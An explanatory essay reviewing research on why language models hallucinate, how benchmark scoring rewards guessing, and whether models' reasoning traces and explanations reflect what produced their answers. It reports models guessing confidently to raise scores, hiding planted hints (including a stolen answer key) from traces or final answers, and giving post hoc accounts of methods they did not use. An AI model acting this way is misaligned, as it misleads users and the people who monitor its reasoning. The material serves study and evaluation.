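Sorting correct statements from incorrect ones is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so the model has to have seen the date. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, derived a bound on the error rate for such facts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection of text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, roughly 20% of the next 1,000 such statements would be about people whose birthday hasn't appeared yet. If a model trained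 on that collection is asked about people in the same proportions, about 20% of the questions will be about birthdays it hasn't seen. It will still answer with a date, because dates follow such questions in its training text.

The 2025 paper extends the bound to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

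where *s* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a billion examples, the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples the third term is 0.9 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can get almost as low as the bound, so there is little room to tighten it.

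The bound is close to zero for facts repeated often in the training text, such as national capitals, and models rarely get those wrong. Marta's 30-day deadline may appear on only one page from one city, so models are more likely to get it wrong, as they are with an obscure person's birthday.

A model can state an error as certain without being overconfident internally. If asked for a person's birthday, it could give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is perfect calibration, and still write "7 March" in the same form as it writes Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. He was born in autumn. A user who asked only once would see a single date, without the uncertainty that the repeated answers reveal.

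### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training removes some errors and could teach the model to decline such questions. But developers choose between training methods partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing raises its average score even when *p* is only 1%.

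Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its ten-point scale may still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a hallucination. This kind of scoring can rank a model that guesses above one that makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

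They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. If the instruction is to answer only when confidence is above *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. When *t* is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula and the 2026 version give 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. At 80%, it would average 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

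| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add the "open rubric", a question that includes the grading rule for errors. Without that information, a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses could each suit some purpose, and the choice of penalty would determine which scored higher. An open rubric lets the same model guess when told that errors carry no penalty and decline when told that they carry a large one.

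Four models answered SimpleQA with and without a simple check, in a test of how scoring affects the case for a safer method. With the check, the model answers twice, compares the answers and declines if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

| | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
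| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced errors by about a third in Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two thirds in the other models. It also lowered accuracy in every model, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated the rubric, the check improved the score at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

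The same experiment gives some evidence about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers rarely publish calibration results, but behaviour under a stated penalty is a usable substitute. With penalties of 3 and 9, and without the check, all four models had negative scores. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75%. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but they would still have scored better by declining every question.

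### Objections to the argument

The bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies to models that imitate their training text, so despite the title, it doesn't prove that hallucination is permanent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, but only by leaving some questions unanswered, which users may not accept.

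A more technical worry is what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on the 2023 framework, notes that the framework defines a "fact" as anything the source of the training documents could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. This objection applies less to the 2025 argument, which divides statements into valid and false ones without reference to the training text. But that argument still assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains many, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise the error rate, so the lower bound would still hold.

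The bound also accounts for only some errors. Books and articles are mentioned in many places, so few references should appear just once, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues concede this and suggest that neural networks store such facts less reliably than a database would. The bound doesn't account for errors in counting letters either. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three, probably because it processes chunks of text instead of letters. A related model that spelled the word out first counted correctly. Missing facts also don't explain the semantic illusions that made up most of the errors in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

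The claim about grading is harder to assess. Arithmetic shows that guessing scores better under right-or-wrong marking, but how much this explains current models' behaviour is an empirical question. The experiment with four models doesn't answer it, because it varied the scoring and the instructions but not the training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical". Kim and colleagues found that most confabulations turned into admissions of doubt when the instructions invited doubt, which fits the idea that models guess by default. But this result comes from two small models and doesn't show where the default came from.

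It is also unclear whether the proposed scoring would carry over to ordinary use. Marta didn't tell her chatbot how sure it had to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so questions without one are closer to real life. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedges such as "I would guess". Connecting the model to a search engine would leave it fewer facts to guess, but right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

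Leaderboards have begun to penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* currently lists nine tests in its main index, which ranks models by overall ability, and one of them subtracts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues wanted penalties inside the established tests, so this only partly follows their proposal, but wrong guesses can now hurt a developer's place in the index.

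### What training on human approval does to confidence

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the training is based on human approval, the scores come from people who compare answers, or from a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Training can shift the model's confidence for two reasons.

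Training that rewards a model for right answers can make it overconfident, even if no people judge the answers. Suppose that for some kind of question, A is the right answer 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. A model trained to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 60%. A model that earns a point for each right answer does better by always choosing A. It is then right 60% of the time, but if it chose A and B in proportion, it would be right only 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the model's probability of A towards 100%, even though A is no more likely to be right than before.

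The other reason is that training relies on human raters, who can reward only what they notice. A rater who knows no tax law might have to choose between "You have 60 days" and "I think it is 60 days, but check the notice". If raters prefer the more certain version in 60 of 100 such pairs, whether or not the deadline is right, training will make certain wording more common in right and wrong answers alike. Answers will lose their warnings without becoming more accurate. Raters who checked the facts, or were told to reward doubt where it was justified, could produce the opposite effect.

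The evidence for this shift is thin. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts, published by OpenAI in 2023, of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave to the options matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The charts cover one old model, show internal probabilities and not wording, and compare the model before and after reinforcement learning as a whole. The results fit the pull towards always choosing option A at least as well as they fit a preference for confident prose. Vempala blames post-training that penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error, which would be a third explanation.

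Some loss of calibration is also desirable. In the 2025 argument, δ measures how far a model departs from imitating its training text. A model that declines every question about an obscure birthday has a large δ, but its users are better off. Training on human approval has also reduced some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But it can make the remaining wrong answers more convincing, so fewer errors don't necessarily make users safer.

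### Three rates for the same errors

News reports use "hallucination rate" for three different measures. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 20% if the wrong answers are divided by all the questions, 25% if they are divided by the questions it attempted, and 50% if they are divided by the questions it didn't answer correctly.

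The test in the Artificial Analysis index is AA-Omniscience, which measures factual recall. The original version had 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced it in October 2026 and dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Both versions report accuracy across all questions and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The published "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. In the example above it would be 50%.

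A model's accuracy minus its net score is the share of all questions it answered wrongly. The figures below are calculated this way from published scores, except for the two Gemini 4 models, where the published hallucination rate supplied the missing number. "At most" marks models whose accuracy was not in the published top three, and so could be no higher than the third-place score.

| Model and setting | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
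|---|---|---|---|
| **Original version** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most 60% |
| **Version 1.1** | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66% | at most 18% | at most 53% |
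| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 48% | 2–4% | 4% |

The 86% for GPT-5.5 is how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacked the right one. Across all questions, it answered 57% correctly and 37% wrongly, or about 0.65 wrong answers for each right one. The website Live in the Future reported 1.51 confidently wrong answers for each right one because it divided the 86% by the 57%, even though the two percentages have different denominators. In *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, DeepLearning.AI fairly describes the model as knowing more than its peers but admitting ignorance less often.

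A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. On the original version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, with about a billion parameters. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly all the questions it would get wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%, but it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly, because its net score would then have put it in the top three.

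Which model is best therefore depends on how heavily errors count. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gets over four times as many wrong. The net score subtracts one point per error, which puts Carbon ahead by 54 to 46. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 3 points, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 and Fable about 2. Ranking by accuracy alone would put Fable first. The rescoring is a little unfair to Fable, since it answered without instructions about the 3-point penalty.

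Publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 of the original questions, which developers could in theory have trained on, but it found that net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. A bigger limit is that these are hard questions for specialists, so a 22% error rate here doesn't predict the rate on everyday requests. Artificial Analysis also found that different models led in different fields, so a lawyer and a programmer might reasonably rank them differently.

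### What automatic detectors catch

Separate software might warn users when a model doesn't. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods, published between 2021 and 2025, for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors look for signs of uncertainty, either in the wording, in differences in meaning between several answers to the same question, or in the model's internal activity. Detectors score replies from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the reply is more likely to be a hallucination.

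On average, the seven detectors gave scores of 0.61 to expressed-uncertainty errors, 0.54 to confabulations, which no rewording corrects, and 0.43 to semantic illusions. They missed 23% of the expressed-uncertainty errors, 34% of the confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. Inviting the models to say "I don't know" left few confabulations, and the detectors missed 50% of those. The miss rate for semantic illusions stayed at 36%.

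Kim and colleagues conclude that these tools mostly measure admitted doubt, which a reader could see without them. That may be slightly harsh, because the labels describe whole questions, not individual replies. The single reply a detector saw may have been an error stated with certainty, which would have been useful to flag. The gap in miss rates is also uncertain because results varied widely across methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points around the 50% figure.

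Confabulations are hard to catch because they contain no hedging and the model may give the same answer each time it is asked, so detectors that check wording or compare repeated answers can miss them. Methods that use the model's internal activity detected them best among uncertainty-based methods. Correcting them was harder than detecting them, even for methods that add outside knowledge.

This also limits the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested, which stops errors only when the model finds that its two answers disagree. Wrong answers that the model judged consistent still got through, on a share of all questions that ranged from 9% for Gemini 3 Pro to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

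### Fewer errors, stated more confidently?

The Axios article claims that AI models are making fewer errors but stating them more confidently. It gives examples of convincing mistakes but doesn't measure confidence over time, so both parts of the claim need checking.

Models seem to be making fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues, citing reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. On the original AA-Omniscience, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 40% with Gemini 3 Pro to 22% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy hardly changed, but the newer model declined to answer many of the questions its predecessor had got wrong. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of wrong answers fell from 37% to at most 21%. Progress isn't uniform, since GPT-5.5 came out after Gemini 3.1 Pro and did worse. The comparison also covers only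 models that led at least one of the published rankings or came close.

If "more confidently" means guessing more often instead of admitting ignorance, the same results suggest the opposite. When Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 91% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. AA-Omniscience can't test whether the wording of wrong answers has become more certain, because it doesn't grade phrasing.

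The claim could still be true of the errors that remain. Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and hedges on 20 of those. A newer model learns to decline most of the questions it would have hedged on, so it gets only 17 wrong and hedges on 2 of those. The share of errors stated without hedging rises from 50% to 88%, but the number of such errors falls from 20 to 15. Users of the newer model see fewer confident errors, but they also see fewer hedged errors, which could have taught them that the model makes mistakes.

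## Whether a model's explanation matches what produced its answer

Someone who finds no warning in an answer may look for one in the model's explanation. But the text alone can't show whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what led the model to its answer. Marta's chatbot could have generated its sentence about slow post even if no such rule had played a part in its choice of 60 days. Researchers therefore run experiments on the model. They plant a hint and check whether the explanation mentions it, delete sentences from the reasoning and see what changes, or measure the model's internal activity while it generates text.

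### Planting a hint

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on models that generate long reasoning traces. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

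Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that others can run them. For example, a model might answer C to a chemistry question. Young then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model switches to B, the hint counts as having influenced it, and a trace that gives only chemical reasons for B is unfaithful. In other hints, Young claimed that the model had chosen B in an earlier conversation, that the question's metadata listed B as the answer, that the grading software would mark B correct, or that someone had obtained the answer key without authorization and it listed B.

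Across 498 multiple-choice questions, these hints changed 10,276 answers, about a third of those they could have changed. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had almost no effect on the rate, but the type of hint had a large effect. Traces acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time and the supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Young suggests that training teaches models to point out rule-breaking but not deference, which is plausible but untested.

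The test assumes that the hint caused the switch, but Young ran each question only once without a hint. Guo, Yan and colleagues found in their study of sycophancy that models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason. If a model switched to B by chance, there was no influence from the hint to report in its trace. Asking each question several times without a hint would show how often models switch by chance.

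Models may also be more likely to acknowledge misleading hints than helpful ones. Young cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Much of what influences a chatbot in ordinary use is helpful, so tests with misleading hints could make its explanations look more complete than they are.

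Training can also influence an answer, even when the prompt contains no hint. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarize pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what the models had learned. (They use "faithful" for a summary that matches its source, not for an explanation that matches what produced the answer.) Every model was less accurate when reporting claims that conflicted with what it had learned, by 4 to 32 percentage points. When GPT-4o reasoned before summarizing, its most common failure was to discuss structure or style in its reasoning and then change the claim without disclosing the change.

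### What counts as admitting the hint

For DeepSeek-R1, Young's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies. The two studies also judged traces differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, also by Young (2026), shows how much this matters by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. The first searches for telltale phrases. The second runs the same search, then passes the traces without a match to a panel of three language models. The third uses a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

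| Traces counted as acknowledging the hint | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier answer | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grading software | 79.8% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| **All** | **74.4%** | **82.6%** | **69.7%** |

Most of the disagreement is about traces that mention the hint but don't give it as a reason for the answer. A typical trace mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and concludes "I also arrive at B". The phrase search counts this as faithful because it finds the mention of the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 counts it as unfaithful because the trace presents the conclusion as independent. For the professor hint, 883 traces had an acknowledgement that only the panel method found, and 2 had one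 that only Claude Sonnet 4 found.

Young calls both readings defensible, and they answer different questions. But if "faithful" means naming what led to the answer, the stricter reading is better here. The model chose B only after the hint appeared, so a claim to have reached B independently is misleading even if the trace mentions the professor earlier. Someone reading the trace might still find the mention useful, because it shows there was outside advice to be suspicious of.

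Claude Sonnet 4 isn't always stricter, though. With the metadata hint, it classified a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement. The study has no human judgements to resolve such cases.

The choice of classifier can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the panel method, at 98.9%, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 was the classifier, at 68.3%. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. The correlation between the rankings was 0.67, so the two methods roughly agree on which models are near the top or bottom but not on the order in between.

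Another objection to the hint test would apply even if classifiers agreed perfectly. In a 2025 paper that Young cites, Zaman and Srivastava argued that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine option B more closely and find a real argument for it. The trace would then describe that argument accurately but leave out the hint's role in finding it. This trace would count as unfaithful under the hint test, although "incomplete" might be a fairer description.

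### Removing steps from the reasoning

Researchers can also test whether the written reasoning affects the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answers changed. If an answer depends on the reasoning, a mistake in the reasoning should often change the answer. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

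Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including reviews, school mathematics and medical questions. They divided each model's reasoning into sentences, deleted one sentence and asked for the answer again, repeating this for every sentence. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also presented each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share that lead back to the original answer by themselves. Their combined score is

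$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

One review read "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 called it negative and explained why in five steps, including that "slow" points to a flaw and that the tone is critical. Deleting any one step left the answer unchanged, and any one step alone was enough to reproduce it, so the explanation scored 0. MiniMax-M2.5 gave the same answer in nine steps. Deleting the step that said "very, very" strengthens the criticism changed the answer to positive. Overall, 44% of its steps changed the answer when deleted (necessity) and 67% reproduced it on their own (sufficiency), which gives a score of about 0.15.

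| Model | Necessity, reviews | Sufficiency, reviews | Necessity, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 98.9% | 10.9% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |

Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three modes of reasoning. Reasoning is "genuine" if it improves accuracy and its individual steps matter, "scaffolding" if it improves accuracy but its individual steps hardly matter, and "decoration" if it doesn't improve accuracy and its individual steps hardly matter. They conclude that most leading models produce decoration, but that o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models reason genuinely because their developers trained them with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

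The low scores are easier to believe than this interpretation of them. Each test repeats the original question, so a capable model can solve it again and ignore the damaged reasoning. A sentence may have helped produce the original answer even if the model can reach that answer without it, which is all that low necessity shows. Good reasoning is also often redundant. If two separate arguments each support the answer on their own, deleting one sentence damages at most one of them, and the answer stays the same. Basu and Chakraborty therefore overstate how much redundancy is needed when they reply that it could explain GPT-5.4's 0.1% only if the model had at least 1,000 independent lines of argument about each review.

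The high scores have a different problem. A review is either positive or negative, so random guessing would reproduce the original answer about half the time. But o4-mini reproduced it in only 1.6% of tests when given the whole review and one sentence of its own reasoning. The most likely explanation is that many replies were blank or unreadable and the software counted them as changed answers, which would also inflate the necessity scores. Kimi-K2.5, the main example of scaffolding, scored 0% on the same kind of question when told to answer without reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty rule out a formatting problem because three versions of the instructions gave the same result, but a model that couldn't judge reviews at all should still get about half of them right.

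They found one error in how their software read answers. On a news-sorting task, the software first gave Claude Opus an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After the correction, the figures were 86% and 3.5%.

The claim about training is also doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty classify Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained with reinforcement learning, based on its behaviour, but xAI said when it launched Grok 4 in 2025 that it had used such training to improve the model's reasoning. So the mode's low score isn't evidence that such training matters. Young lists GPT-OSS-120B as trained with reinforcement learning, yet its scores here are among the lowest.

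A smaller experiment in the same study is more convincing because it changes the questions but keeps the models the same. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Conflicting cues raised necessity from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Written reasoning seems to matter more when the evidence conflicts.

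When the prompt told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it generated about 18 steps instead of 12, but necessity was only slightly higher, at 15.4% compared with 14.1% for the standard prompt. A user who makes the same request of a chatbot will probably get a longer explanation that is no more faithful.

### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can study a model's reasoning without damaging it by measuring the model's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from this activity, and applied them throughout the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At the same points, a separate language model read only the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer. If the probe can identify the answer long before it can be identified from the text, the model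 is generating what looks like deliberation about a question it has already settled. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

For example, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before the model had generated a word of reasoning. The model still began its trace by writing that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe's confidence changed along with the reasoning. It rose to 90% for option B, which would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the trace moved on to Python 3, which the question had specified, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

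The first pattern was typical of easier questions. On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes did well from the start and the text caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probes' rate of improvement and the text's, where zero means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged somewhat even on hard questions.

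Even when a probe finds information about the answer, the model might still use the remaining text to check it. Two further tests suggest that this checking seldom matters on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer at once, it often gave its eventual answer even when interrupted early. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they cut the text by 68% while keeping 97% of the accuracy.

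Expressions of doubt in a trace were more informative than its length. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking appeared about 4.5 times per 100 steps when the probe's confidence fell below 90% at some point, and about 2 times when it stayed at 90% or above. In some tests these moments tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction, but in others they came before it or bore no relation to it. A "wait" in the text is therefore weak evidence that the model has just changed its answer.

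A post hoc explanation can also describe a different method from the one the model used. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the way the model had added them.

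### Comparing the trace with the final answer

Many users never open the reasoning trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) checks whether information in the trace reaches the final answer. Young uses the same experiment as *Lie to Me*, counts 10,506 answers that followed a hint, and searches the trace and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. A case counts as a divergence if, for example, the trace refers to the unauthorized answer key but the final answer gives only chemical reasons for B.

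| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace doesn't** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

When the trace mentioned the hint, the final answer left it out 63% of the time. The percentage of all cases where only the trace mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, though some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers may have been cut off. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its trace in 93% of 819 cases, but never in its final answer.

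Hints from the professor were the most likely to appear in both places, at 58.8%, but had one of the lowest rates of acknowledgement when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the traces. Both results can be right because the word search counts mentions of the professor even when the model then presents its conclusion as independent, which models often do. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't count those cases as acknowledgement.

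The search words were broad, including "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which also turn up in ordinary reasoning. Traces often run to thousands of words, so they have far more chances to match by accident than short answers do. The 55.4% may therefore be too high, although accidental matches can't easily explain a model whose answers never mention the hint.

Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models suppress the information, but a short answer leaves out most of the trace anyway. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* proposes a less sinister cause: developers reward only the final answer, so training doesn't encourage models to repeat the admission there. Nobody has tested that explanation on these models. Whatever the cause, a user who reads only the answer gets reasons that omit something the trace mentioned.

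### Can an unfaithful trace still be informative?

GPT-OSS-120B's results on all these tests show why "faithful" needs a more precise meaning. The model acknowledged hints in its reasoning traces in 85% or 95% of cases, depending on the classifier, which was one of the better results in *Lie to Me*, but it never mentioned them in its final answers. Deleting a sentence from its reasoning about reviews almost never changed the answer, and on easy questions researchers could read the answer from its internal activity well before it appeared in the text.

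These results are compatible, because a trace can mention the professor and still contain five sentences of chemistry that had no effect on the answer. But a developer could describe this model as unusually faithful or unusually unfaithful by choosing which test to report.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, responded to the low hint-test scores in 2025. According to Young, it argued that traces can be informative even when they are unfaithful. This is a reasonable reply on behalf of people who monitor models. Copying a professor's answer takes no reasoning, so a model can do it without leaving anything in the trace. A plan with many steps is harder to carry out without any of it appearing there, and Boppana and colleagues found that text and internal activity advanced together more closely on hard questions. Young's figures also fit METR's argument, because the traces mentioned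 the hint in about 88% of cases, even though few would pass a strict test of faithfulness.

The reply doesn't help Marta much. A company that monitors thousands of traces can tolerate some omissions, because a recurring problem will show up eventually. Marta has one answer, and the omission in her case may be the refund deadline. She also wants to know whether she has 60 days, not what the model will do next.

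### Faithful and diagnostic explanations

Whether an explanation is faithful and whether the answer is right are separate questions, which gives four possible cases. Suppose that Marta had uploaded her notice, which gives her 30 days to appeal:

| | Right answer: 30 days | Wrong answer: 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | "The notice gives you 30 days", and the model used that line | "The limit for tax refunds is 60 days, and it applies here", and the model used that limit |
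| **Unfaithful explanation** | "The notice gives you 30 days", but the model recalled the number from a website | "The law allows for slow post", but the model used the refund limit |

The two explanations for 30 days are identical and equally useful to Marta. She can find the line on the notice and confirm the deadline, however the model arrived at it. Similarly, someone who checks that 6 and 9 make 15 and carries the 1 has good reason to believe that 36 and 59 make 95. A valid proof is still valid even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

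The difference between those two explanations matters to the chatbot's developer. If next year's notice allows 45 days, a model that reads the notice will answer 45, while one that recalls the website will answer 30. A developer who believed the unfaithful explanation would wrongly expect the model to answer 45. Anyone who has to predict what a model will do in new cases therefore needs to know what produced its earlier answers.

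The developer can see exactly what to fix from the faithful explanation for 60 days. That explanation helps Marta only if she knows that an appeal and a refund claim are different. If she doesn't, it may convince her more than the sentence about slow post, because the refund limit exists and she can look it up. She could still miss the deadline even though the explanation is faithful.

Marta needs a diagnostic explanation, one that helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether an explanation is diagnostic depends on what she knows and can check, and on what the model generates when it is wrong. A pointer to a line on the notice would be useless to somebody who had thrown the notice away. And if the model supports wrong deadlines with equally convincing references that nobody can check, its explanations aren't diagnostic, even if some of them are valid.

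A faithful explanation can help a user judge an answer when she can recognize the real cause as a bad reason. If a chatbot's explanation were "I said 60 days because you suggested it", Marta would know that the answer added nothing to her own guess. But if the cause were a confusion between two laws she has never read, or a pair of internal pathways for adding numbers, knowing it wouldn't help her judge whether the answer is right.

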